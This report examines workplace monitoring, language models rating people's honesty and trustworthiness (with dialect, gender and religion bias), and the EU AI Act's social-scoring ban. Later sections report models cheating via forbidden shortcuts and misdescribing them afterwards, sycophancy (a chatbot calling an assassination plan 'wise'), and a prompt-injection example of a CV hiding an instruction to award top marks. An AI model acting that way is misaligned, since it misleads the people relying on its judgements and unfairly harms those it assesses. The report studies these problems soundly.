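In a survey of more than 100 American employees, Thiel and colleagues found the opposite of the restaurant study's result. Monitored employees were substantially more likely than unmonitored ones to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. But employers with a theft problem have more reason to install monitoring, so the survey does not establish whether monitoring causes misconduct or the reverse.

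*Stripped of agency* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 200 employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat. They warned half of the employees to expect electronic surveillance. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more than the rest.

This is stronger evidence than the survey, but it comes from a short task for strangers. Participants could not lose a job, and they may have doubted that the surveillance would lead to anything, whereas a waiter may believe that the software will show his manager a missing payment and that he could be fired for it.

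In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder tested how monitoring employees affects conduct that is not monitored. They hired students to identify euro coins and did not monitor their punctuality. They checked some students' work and penalised mistakes either mildly or harshly. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual in both cases.

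Belot and Schröder suggest that the students were retaliating because the checks implied distrust. The theft figures don't fit this very well, since about one student in ten stole coins and monitoring made no difference. Perhaps people will turn up late to get back at an employer but won't steal from one. An employer who looked only at the number of mistakes would still have considered harsh monitoring a success.

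### Feeling less responsible

Thiel and colleagues attribute the extra cheating to people feeling less responsible for their actions. People usually have their own standards as well as a fear of punishment, but when someone else polices their behaviour, they may leave it to that person to decide what is right and wrong. In questionnaires, monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour.

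This differs from crowding out through payment, since the monitored employees had no new reward to replace their old reasons for being honest. It is closer to Stanley Milgram's account of his electric shock experiments, in which he believed that people who obeyed orders stopped seeing their actions as their own. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results* describes a way to test Milgram's idea without relying on self-reports. In an earlier experiment, participants who acted under coercion perceived a longer gap between their action and its result than participants who chose freely. Psychologists treat this as a sign that people feel less in control of their actions.

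Monitoring resembles coercion only in part. Milgram's participants could say that they were following instructions, but an employee who cheats under surveillance is doing what the employer forbids. The questionnaires also leave some doubt about cause and effect, because people who have just cheated may blame the person in charge as an excuse. To rule this out, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel, for example by having half of them sign their work, and then see whether monitoring still leads to more cheating.

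Thiel and colleagues varied how fairly they treated participants. The administrator was more respectful to some than to others, and some did not get the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt they had been treated justly. This agrees with what Nagin and colleagues found among the callers, and here the treatment was part of the experiment. However, withholding promised money is an extreme form of unfairness, so the result may reflect the harm of treating people badly more than the benefit of a polite manager.

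The researchers advise employers to give staff a say in what is monitored, access to their own data and a clear explanation of the monitoring's purpose. They cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. Acceptance is useful, but employees who accept a system can still evade it.

### When the threat outweighs the resentment

A hypothetical example shows how monitoring could reduce theft in restaurants yet increase cheating in an experiment. Suppose a caller earns $2 for each false pledge and would lose $50 if the company caught her. Cheating bothers her as much as losing $3 would, so she stays honest without monitoring. Monitoring then makes her feel less responsible, and cheating bothers her only as much as losing $1 would.

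| Situation | Expected penalty | Her own reluctance | Total deterrent | Cheats for $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | $3.00 | $3.00 | No |
| Company catches 1% of false pledges | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Company catches 5% of false pledges | $2.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 | No |
| Company catches 1%, but treats her fairly | $0.50 | $2.50 | $3.00 | No |

If the company catches only 1% of false pledges, the employee's fear of getting caught doesn't make up for the reluctance to lie that the company has taken away. The company has to catch more than 2% to keep her honest, and more than 4% to give her a stronger reason to be honest than she had at the start. Weak monitoring can therefore be worse than none. This would explain why Belot and Schröder saw better work only under harsh penalties, and why Thiel's participants, who had little to fear, cheated more.

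In this example, monitoring can also worsen conduct it doesn't cover. If the caller could make $2 by padding her expenses, which nobody checks, the expected penalty would be zero and her remaining reluctance of $1 would not stop her, although she would have stayed honest before the monitoring began. Stricter checks on pledges would not prevent this, and monitoring expenses too might only move the problem again.

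### Effects across many workplaces

Two reviews that pool the results of earlier studies suggest that monitoring does little to improve performance on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is effectively zero. Monitored employees had slightly more stress (0.11), slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more misconduct that harms their employer (0.09).

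These effects are small. If half of a large workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of every 100 monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with 46 of every 100 unmonitored employees. Monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. Many of the studies were surveys, so some of the link with misconduct could again come from employers who installed monitoring because staff were misbehaving.

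Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) analysed 94 samples with more than 23,000 people in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it raised stress whatever form it took. Employees had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was transparent and less invasive.

An average near zero is consistent with the restaurant study, because the reviews combine systems that check for a single offence with systems that record everything someone types, and they include measures of performance ranging from sales to the number of ideas in a laboratory task. But the reviews make it hard to defend general-purpose monitoring on the grounds that it obviously improves performance. An employer who wants to use it should have evidence that the particular system works in that kind of job.

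### Monitoring by AI

A language model could rate how cooperative or honest an employee's messages seem, but most published experiments on AI monitoring involve simpler systems. These experiments mainly test how people react when they believe an algorithm is assessing them.

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared reactions to human and algorithmic monitoring in four experiments, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In two of them, participants who thought an algorithm was monitoring them performed worse at generating ideas than those who thought a person was. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less free under an algorithm and said they would resist it more, but both effects were smaller when the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. Responses to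 an imaginary job are weak evidence of how people would behave in a real one. The drop in performance is more convincing, although generating ideas for a researcher is very different from working under the same system for a year.

In *It's not my responsibility*, Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms that restrict what workers can decide for themselves. Participants in their experimental work played customer service staff answering travellers' emails, a few of which posed an ethical dilemma. Working with a restrictive algorithm made people more likely to behave unethically and led them to shift responsibility away from themselves. This supports Thiel and colleagues' explanation, though restricting people's choices is different from recording what they do. Many workplace systems do both, so it would be useful to know which has the larger effect.

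Supervisors may also feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence of this effect among people who use AI recommendations. If a model flags an employee as possibly dishonest, her manager may treat the warning as the software's decision, and she may leave it to the software to judge her conduct. Neither would then feel responsible for whether the accusation is true.

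A more capable model could take into account that a scanner was idle because the worker was cleaning up broken glass. It could also strengthen the deterrent by catching more offences. But it would have to collect much more information about each worker, and the studies give no reason to expect that people would resent the monitoring less.

### Which conduct improves

Monitoring works best on specific acts that software can detect reliably and that employees know will have consequences, such as deleting a paid item from a bill or inventing a pledge. Most employees already agree that these acts are wrong, and the employer can check for them with records it needs anyway. Monitoring is much less likely to improve conduct that depends on goodwill, such as arriving on time when nobody checks or helping a colleague with work that counts towards someone else's figures. Helping can lower a worker's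 score if it leaves her scanner idle.

As with rewards, a clean record under monitoring is weak evidence of honesty. The call-centre company could not tell its honest callers from those it had merely deterred from cheating until the checks seemed to weaken.

Employers could test whether monitoring improves anything beyond the figures it tracks by introducing it at randomly chosen sites first and comparing those sites with the rest on things the software does not record. For example, a restaurant chain could count missing stock by hand, and a warehouse could ask new staff how much help they got in their first month. If theft at the till fell but more bottles disappeared from the cellar, the chain would know that its waiters had switched from stealing cash to stealing stock.

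## AI systems as judges of people

A language model can rate how honest, kind or hard-working someone seems from the text of their emails or an interview. In experiments, models' ratings usually followed the description of a person more closely than people's ratings did, but they also varied with the person's dialect, religion and gender, and between models. People present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them, so the text is a less reliable guide to what they are like.

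### How a language model rates a person

The user gives the model a text, such as an interview transcript, together with a list of criteria and a scale. The model writes its reasons and a score, and ordinary software extracts the score. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) includes the prompt for one such task, classifying chatbots' replies to users as praise, criticism or neither. The prompt defined the scores +1, 0 and −1 and gave sample phrases for each. It then presented the chatbot's reply and asked the model to explain what position the reply took before choosing a score.

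An employer could take a prompt that has a language model score a chatbot's reply for praise and, within minutes, change it to score an applicant's interview for honesty. To build a credit score, a lender needs records of whether past borrowers repaid, which tie the score to repayment. A language model can produce an honesty score without such records, even if nobody has compared its scores with anyone's conduct.

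Other studies have used different formats. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the writer of a short introduction was hireable. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including politeness and laziness.

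A model can give the same text different scores on different runs, for reasons that have nothing to do with the person being judged, so Kondapally and colleagues ran each rating five times and kept the most common score. If a model gives one of two possible answers 70% of the time, the majority of five runs will match that answer about 84% of the time. If that answer is prejudiced, this method makes the prejudiced score more frequent.

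Small changes to a prompt's wording can have unpredictable effects, so Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of each question in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. A model that reads two people's texts together might also favour whichever comes first, and an operator can check for this by swapping them.

Models differ in how often they pass judgement. Among Peterson's six models, GPT-3.5 praised or criticised users' plans to support or oppose a news source 88% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so 35% of the time. In Törnberg's experiment on names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to about 70% of the questions, because safety filters blocked some of those about negative traits. An employer that used a second model to fill the gaps would be comparing staff on two scales. The same could happen if the developer updated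 the model during a round of appraisals.

### How people present themselves to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, most of whom were applying for a real or imaginary job, college place or research panel. Those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than those who expected a human to.

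One study asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college. They thought that an AI would put more emphasis on analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.19), and they adjusted their answers to match. In another study, some participants first described themselves without hearing about any assessor, which gave the researchers a baseline:

| Expected assessor | Average analytical self-rating, out of 7 |
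|---|---|
| None | 5.42 |
| Human | 5.60 |
| AI | 5.85 |

A human assessor moved people away from their usual self-description too, but the AI moved them more than twice as far.

A few days later, the participants described themselves again, many with a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts only people who rate themselves above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Some others would get it only with a human assessor, so switching from human to AI assessment would raise the share accepted by less than 27 percentage points. The paper's main text does not report how many are in this second group, but if the ratings follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spread imply about one in ten participants. People also describe themselves a little differently from one day to the next, so the assessor did not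 cause every change. The cut-off was an illustration, though others gave similar patterns.

People also changed their answers when something real was at stake. The researchers told 1,789 online workers that a ranking task would decide who joined a paid research pool. The workers ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical. The positions of those four add up to 10 if they fill the top places and 26 if they fill the bottom ones. The median total was 16 for workers who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person. Even a difference this small can decide who gets in when many applicants are close to a cut-off.

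The effect seems to come from people's beliefs about what AI systems score highly. In one experiment, participants who had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong then presented themselves much as they would to a human. Telling people that a human will make the final decision, as some employers do, reduced the effect without removing it.

The effect may be stronger among younger people, as it was in a sample chosen to represent the American population. If an employer actually preferred analytical answers, older applicants could lose out only because they had not adapted to the AI. But the researchers tested many personal characteristics and only age made a clear difference, so this result could be due to chance.

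People who expected an AI assessor also put less emphasis on ethical and social considerations, a side result that should be more concerning to anyone who wants an AI to judge character. A considerate person might leave out the evidence an AI would need to recognise that they are considerate. However, these people were applying for jobs and had no reason to think the AI was assessing their morals. If an employer announced that the AI was rating kindness, applicants would probably describe themselves as kinder, and their descriptions would again be poor evidence.

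### Trust decisions by models and people

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models from OpenAI and Google with 1,000 human participants. Each model or participant read about someone and then made a decision that depended on trust, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. They also rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity. The descriptions varied in these three traits and in the person's age, gender and religion. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations with the models.

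Both the models and the human participants trusted people more when the descriptions made them sound capable and honest. The table gives the correlation between each rating and the decision for GPT-5, one of the models, and for the human participants.

| Decision | Competence: GPT-5 | Competence: people | Integrity: GPT-5 | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a senior manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
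| Hours with a babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Days with a trip guide | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Size of a loan | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Size of a donation | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The difference is largest for loans, where competence accounted for about 37% of the variation in GPT-5's loans (0.61 squared) but 3% of the variation in people's. Lerman and Dover describe the models as more rigid than people. The loan and babysitter results fit that description, but the table shows hardly any difference for the trip guide, and people were slightly more consistent than GPT-5 when rating the manager.

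The models were more consistent, but they may not have been right. The researchers invented the people in the descriptions, so no one could check whether the babysitter was reliable or the business owner repaid the loan. A person who lends everyone a similar amount might be ignoring useful information, or might think that a short description is a poor reason to treat people differently. The 1920s honesty tests showed that even a long record of varied acts predicts a single new act poorly.

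The models also responded to details that should not have mattered. Most recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman with the same description. Describing the applicant as Jewish raised the loan by about $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. Some models donated up to $1,700 more if the person was 60. The models showed little of this bias when choosing a babysitter or rating a manager.

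Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent biases among the human participants, but they had far fewer answers from people. If the participants were split evenly, each scenario had 200 people, compared with 1,728 runs for each model. Even if people's answers varied no more than a model's, the margin of error for people would be about three times as large, so a bias of a few thousand dollars could easily go unnoticed. The study is good evidence that the models were biased, but weaker evidence that they were more biased than people.

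The models also differed from one another. The correlation between how kind the business owner seemed and the size of the loan was close to zero (0.02) for OpenAI's o3-mini but 0.41 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that one model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalised. One bank could therefore approve an applicant whom another refused, only because the banks had bought different models.

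### Dialect prejudice in earlier models

A transcript can omit a person's religion or age, but dialect is harder to remove because it is part of how the person writes. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, judged people by their dialect. They used pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Neither message mentioned race.

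The researchers put each message into an unfinished sentence of the form "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The strength of the link between a word and the dialect is the average, over all the pairs, of

log [*P*(word | African American English) / *P*(word | standard English)]

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the word after reading the message. A word that is equally likely after both messages scores 0. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one message and 1% after the other, the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

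The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive words, such as "brilliant". Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive, had improved what the models wrote about race but had no clear effect on how they reacted to dialect. Larger models showed more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

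Hofmann and colleagues also had the models decide imaginary trials where the only evidence was a message the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The messages, such as one about a bad dream, were not evidence of a crime, so the right verdict in the first experiment was always an acquittal. The high conviction rates for both groups indicate that the models were not really weighing evidence. The experiment is therefore a good way to test for prejudice but is of little use for predicting how a model would handle a real case file.

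### Dialect and names in newer models

Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes for the texts in African American English.

| Question | Average difference, in percentage points | Models with a difference in this direction |
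|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the speaker self-disciplined? | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The answer about self-discipline is a judgement of character and has nothing to do with grammar. Someone might defend the first answer by saying that many American employers expect standard English at work, but that would not justify this one.

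Names had much smaller effects. Models rated people with typically Black names 6 points lower on self-discipline than people with typically White names, but 3 points higher on hireability. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected for name bias in hiring because it is easy to test for, and went too far. This is a plausible guess, but he did not examine how the companies trained their models. A company that tested its hiring software only by changing the names on CVs could conclude that the software slightly favours Black applicants, and miss that it marks down those who write in African American English.

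The dialect differences may be smaller in real messages. Törnberg added dialect features to his texts systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that models react more strongly when a text contains more of them. Kondapally and colleagues found smaller differences using 2,019 real tweets in African American English and standard English versions written by paid workers. When three models rated the tweets separately, the standard versions scored higher for being articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the difference within pairs. If those differences followed a bell curve, the standard version would score higher in roughly three of every four pairs, though some pairs will tie because scores run from 1 to 5. Scores for determination were almost the same.

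An average difference can also hide unequal treatment. A model that gives half of the dialect tweets one point too many and the other half one point too few has an average difference of zero even though every score is wrong. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction. All three models scored matching tweets differently on every trait. Random variation would produce some of these differences, so they are better evidence of unreliable scoring than of prejudice, but either can lead to an applicant being rejected.

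Employers usually have to choose between applicants, which may make the bias worse. When Kondapally and colleagues showed the models both versions of a tweet side by side, the differences generally grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some other versions of Meta's Llama model did not show this increase. Stating which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias further. This does not necessarily contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models wrote only positive things when race came up directly, because a label such as "African-American Vernacular English" names a way of speaking and may not trigger the same caution.

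The researchers then retrained a small Llama model to give both versions of each tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, the retraining reduced the differences for some traits but increased them for others. It was less reliable when the model compared tweets. Telling a model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended on the wording of the instruction and varied from run to run. An employer could instead have a model rewrite every applicant's text in standard English before scoring it, though a poor rewrite could change what an applicant had said.

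The problem also affects dialects outside the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found that they chose more negative adjectives, of the kind a landlord might use about a tenant, for both Nigerian Pidgin and African American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, did better in some contexts. This suggests the models were reacting to a dialect's status as well as the speaker's nationality or race.

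### Agreement with human moral judgement

Peterson's 2024 experiment tested whether models approve of the same acts as people do. He took 108 actions, such as helping old people or lying to a partner, that 234 survey participants had rated in earlier research. He turned each action and its opposite into statements of intention, sent them to six models and scored the replies as praise, neutral or criticism. He then subtracted the score for the opposite from the score for the action. If a model praised a plan to be a good person (+1) and criticised a plan to be a bad one (−1), the action scored 1 − (−1), or 2, whereas a model that praised everything would score 0.

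The correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.65 for Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5. This is strong agreement, but the actions were simple ones that most people would agree about. The human ratings had also been public since 2021, so they may have been in the models' training data. Agreement was weaker for some types of action.

Peterson's experiment with news sources is somewhat reassuring about political bias. The models appeared to favour left-leaning sources, in most cases because they preferred sources that independent raters considered reliable. Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 still showed some preference for left-leaning sources after he took reliability into account.

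Much less is known about agreement across cultures. Peterson told GPT-4o in five languages that he had decided to leave his wife. The English and French replies treated the decision as final, while the Arabic, Chinese and Russian replies suggested that he might reconsider. He warns against drawing conclusions from a handful of replies. But if the pattern is real, a model that judges people in several countries could apply a different standard in each language without its users noticing.

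Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Researchers who compared the two explain in Scientific American that when people think about moral questions, they consider what caused an event and how it might have turned out differently. The models' justifications reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together. This difference might matter little for a familiar act such as lying to a friend. It could matter more when someone lies for an unusual but good reason, because the model may have seen few similar cases.

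The reasons a model writes beside a score may also leave out what produced it. Törnberg notes that models rarely acknowledge these biases when asked to justify their answers. If an applicant is rejected because of her dialect but told that her answers "lacked professionalism", she could use her appeal to defend those answers and would have little chance of winning.

### Flattery and persuasion

Language models tend to say what pleases the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Peterson recounts an extreme case in which a user told the companion chatbot Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied "that's wise". The user later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. A chatbot like this would be useless for judging its user's plans.

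When an employer uses a model to assess staff, the employer gives it instructions, so the model's sycophancy could disadvantage the employee. If a manager's prompt says that an employee "has been difficult lately", the model may find signs of difficulty in emails that it would otherwise have rated as polite. None of the experiments on trust or dialect tested this, but an employer could easily do so by removing the remark and running the assessment again.

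The person being judged may also be able to influence the score. Lerman and Dover found that models generally gave more weight to signs of kindness than people did, and they suggest this may be linked to sycophancy. GPT-4o mini's ratings of a babysitter's kindness correlated at 0.72 with the number of hours it was willing to leave the children with her, compared with 0.37 for the human participants. A babysitter who knew this could fill her profile with warm language, which is easy to write and doesn't prove that she is patient with children. Seeming kind would not always help, because most of the models lent less to business owners who seemed kind, after controlling for competence and integrity.

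The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, so the study did not test what people could achieve by writing their own. A dishonest applicant could also hide an instruction in a CV, such as an order to award the highest score. If this worked on an honesty test, some of the least honest applicants would get the best scores. This is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as part of its task changes what it does. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the hazards for which the AI security company Gray Swan tests models.

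### Whether AI judges more evenly

People are also unreliable judges, and models have some advantages over them. Lerman and Dover's human participants showed a strong halo effect: if they thought someone was competent, they tended to think the person was kind and honest too. The models rated these traits more independently. A model might therefore rate a forgetful but honest bookkeeper's honesty more fairly than a manager annoyed about missing receipts would.

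Bias is also easier to measure in a model than in a manager. Researchers can give a model the same message in two dialects thousands of times, and its response to one version will not affect its response to the other. A manager would soon notice the repetition. This is partly why the evidence of dialect prejudice in models is so detailed. The lack of similar evidence about a particular manager does not mean that the manager is fair.

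The models' steadiness is less impressive than it appears, because Lerman and Dover compared repeated runs of the same model with single answers from many people. Asking one person the same question 200 times would also give steadier answers than asking 200 people once each. A fairer comparison would have the same people judge similar cases several times, with enough time in between to forget their earlier answers.

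Consistent judgement can also make mistakes harder to escape. Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same model and it always gives her the same score, the chance is 30%. Using different models would reduce this risk, but Törnberg's results suggest it would not help much with dialect, because all 19 models gave it lower scores for hireability.

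### Whether the judge is honest

Models sometimes cheat on their own work, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a high mark without doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

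A model that takes shortcuts could score a long transcript after reading only part of it, then write convincing reasons for the score. Asking the model about the shortcut might not help. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests in which five leading models had to complete cybersecurity tasks under set rules. All five took forbidden shortcuts, and when the testers asked about this afterwards, the models' answers described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

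A model that breaks the rules to finish a hard programming task may still judge people honestly, because it may have nothing to gain by misreporting an interview. Similarly, children who cheated on one of the 1920s honesty tests were often honest on another. An employer would have to test the model on the assessment itself to find out.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the cybersecurity tests, checked its own AI judge in a similar way. The judge was a language model that read the full record of each run and labelled any cheating. Staff revised it several times to reduce false accusations, then compared its labels with cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because it could still miss some, the institute treats its figures as minimum estimates. An employer would find it much harder to check an honesty score this way, because it would first need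 a group of applicants whose honesty it already knew.

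## The European Union's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI to score people's behaviour or traits. An employer in the EU who has a language model rate staff for honesty may be breaking this law, depending on what happens to staff with low scores. The ban has applied to both companies and public bodies since 2 February 2025. No regulator is known to have enforced it, and lawyers disagree about how much of Europe's existing scoring it covers.

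### The conditions of the ban

A score is unlawful only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal traits that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads to worse treatment for some people.
4. That treatment either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

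*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The first condition excludes a lot of scoring. A village official who adds up neighbours' good deeds with a pen and a calculator, as Yang Qiuyun did in Rongcheng, is not using AI. But a company can break the ban just by selling a system that could lead to the banned treatment, even if no one has suffered from it yet.

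The second condition excludes very little. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The Commission counts volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour, and its examples of personal traits include income, address and type of car. Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI score of an individual that would not meet the condition. The words "over a certain period of time" rule out some one-off ratings, and scores given to companies usually fall outside the ban.

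Under the ban, a tax office treats someone worse if it picks them for an extra inspection because of a score, even if the inspection causes no harm. The ban can still apply when a human takes part in the decision, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. The score can also come from a different organisation, as it did in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

Nearly every AI score of a person meets the second condition, and most scores exist to treat people differently, so the fourth condition has to separate lawful from unlawful scoring.

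### Examples on each side of the line

The guidelines contain many examples, and some of them make natural pairs:

| Setting | Banned | Allowed, if the treatment is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud | An agency's fraud score uses a spouse's nationality and behaviour on social platforms | The agency uses lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit |
| Loans | A credit agency judges housing loan applicants on unrelated personal characteristics | A lender uses income, expenses and debts |
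| Insurance | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges more when a device in the car records speeding |
| Everyday conduct | A city withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents over late library books and too little volunteering | A shopping platform offers faster refunds to customers who return few goods |

The city in the last row breaks the ban because its penalty is much too severe for the behaviour. The European Commission gives another example, in which an agency scores families to find children at risk, and officials then take children away after lapses as minor as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine.

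Customer ratings of drivers and hosts are outside the ban, because a platform that averages people's opinions isn't necessarily using AI. The ban does apply if an AI system combines the ratings with other information to evaluate the worker and the other conditions are met. A gig platform that feeds star ratings, cancellations and location data into a model therefore can't assume it is exempt.

### What makes a context unrelated

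Suppose 6% of people who apply for a loan after midnight fail to repay it, compared with 4% of those who apply during the day. A lender could argue that the time of application is related to credit because it helps predict repayment. Genicot reports that some newer credit scores use the time of an online application, along with activity on social networks.

The Commission asks whether there is an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose of the score, and notes that banned uses usually go against people's reasonable expectations. This is a better test than requiring only a statistical link, which would weaken the ban as AI improved, because a capable model can find some link between almost any two parts of a person's life. But expectations can change. If landlords routinely read applicants' social media posts, tenants will come to expect it, and the practice could start to look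 acceptable just because it is common.

The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It treats performance at work as unrelated to fraud in household allowances. But it allows AI systems to use data on how refugees behaved in a camp when deciding about their resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. Obeying camp rules seems no more relevant to doing a job than job performance is to claiming an allowance honestly.

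Legislators can avoid this argument by listing the data that a scorer may use. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and forbids them to take information from social networks. That ban applies even if a lender can show that an applicant's posts predict repayment.

A lawful score can also become unlawful when someone else uses it for another purpose. Genicot describes how landlords, employers and car insurers came to consult credit scores in countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. He argues that similar use in the EU could make an AI credit score a banned social score, even if the credit agency intended it only to help banks. The agency's customers would be breaking the law even if the agency did not know how they were using the score.

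### A landlord, an employer and a city

A landlord might use an AI system to rate how reliable applicants seem from five years of their social media posts, then reject the lowest scorers. The system infers a trait from behaviour over time, and applicants are refused a home because of things they wrote to friends. This is probably banned, because the posts come from an unrelated context. The European Commission expects the people who supply and use a system to show that it uses only data from a related context and that any bad treatment is justified, so the landlord would have to do more than claim that careless posters pay their rent late.

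The Act's exemption for purely personal uses of AI also doesn't cover the landlord, because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. Someone who ran the same check on a possible flatmate might be exempt. In practice, the landlord's main protection is secrecy, since a rejected applicant may never find out that anyone read the posts.

An employer's honesty score is a harder case if it uses only work messages and expense claims and affects only promotions. The data and the decision then come from related contexts, so the ban applies only if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. Refusing to promote someone who submitted three false claims looks proportionate, but refusing to promote someone because a model rates her emails as evasive does not, because she has done nothing wrong for the employer to weigh. Genicot makes a similar point about lenders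 who give people lower scores because their contacts repay badly. A prediction is not an act, so it has no "gravity" to compare with the penalty.

The Commission accepts "specific employee evaluations" in principle, so the employer could probably use some kind of score. The employee's best argument would be that a score cannot justify bad treatment if nobody has shown that it measures honesty. This argument has some support in the guidelines, where the Commission expects companies to show that a system performs as intended. If the model also gave her a lower score because of her dialect, she could have a separate claim under discrimination law.

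The third case is a city that offers cheaper bus passes to residents who volunteer. If clerks log the hours and everyone with 50 hours gets the discount, there is no AI system and the ban doesn't apply. If a model instead uses coordinators' reports to score each volunteer's helpfulness and gives discounts to those with high scores, the city meets the first two conditions. Whether it breaks the ban then depends on how the law treats rewards.

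### Reward-only schemes and Bologna's citizen wallet

A city's discount for volunteers can act as a small fine for not volunteering, even if the city says the discount harms nobody. Suppose 1,000 passengers buy a monthly pass for €40, and the city gives the 200 who volunteer €10 off. The discount costs €2,000 a month. If the city recovers the money by charging the other 800 passengers €2.50 more, they each pay €42.50.

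The European Commission writes that the ban may cover rewards, because preferential treatment for some people means less favourable treatment for others. But the Commission allows the shopping platform in the table to reward customers, since the advantages are justified and everyone else can still return goods in the standard way. The city could make the same argument about passengers who pay the normal fare.

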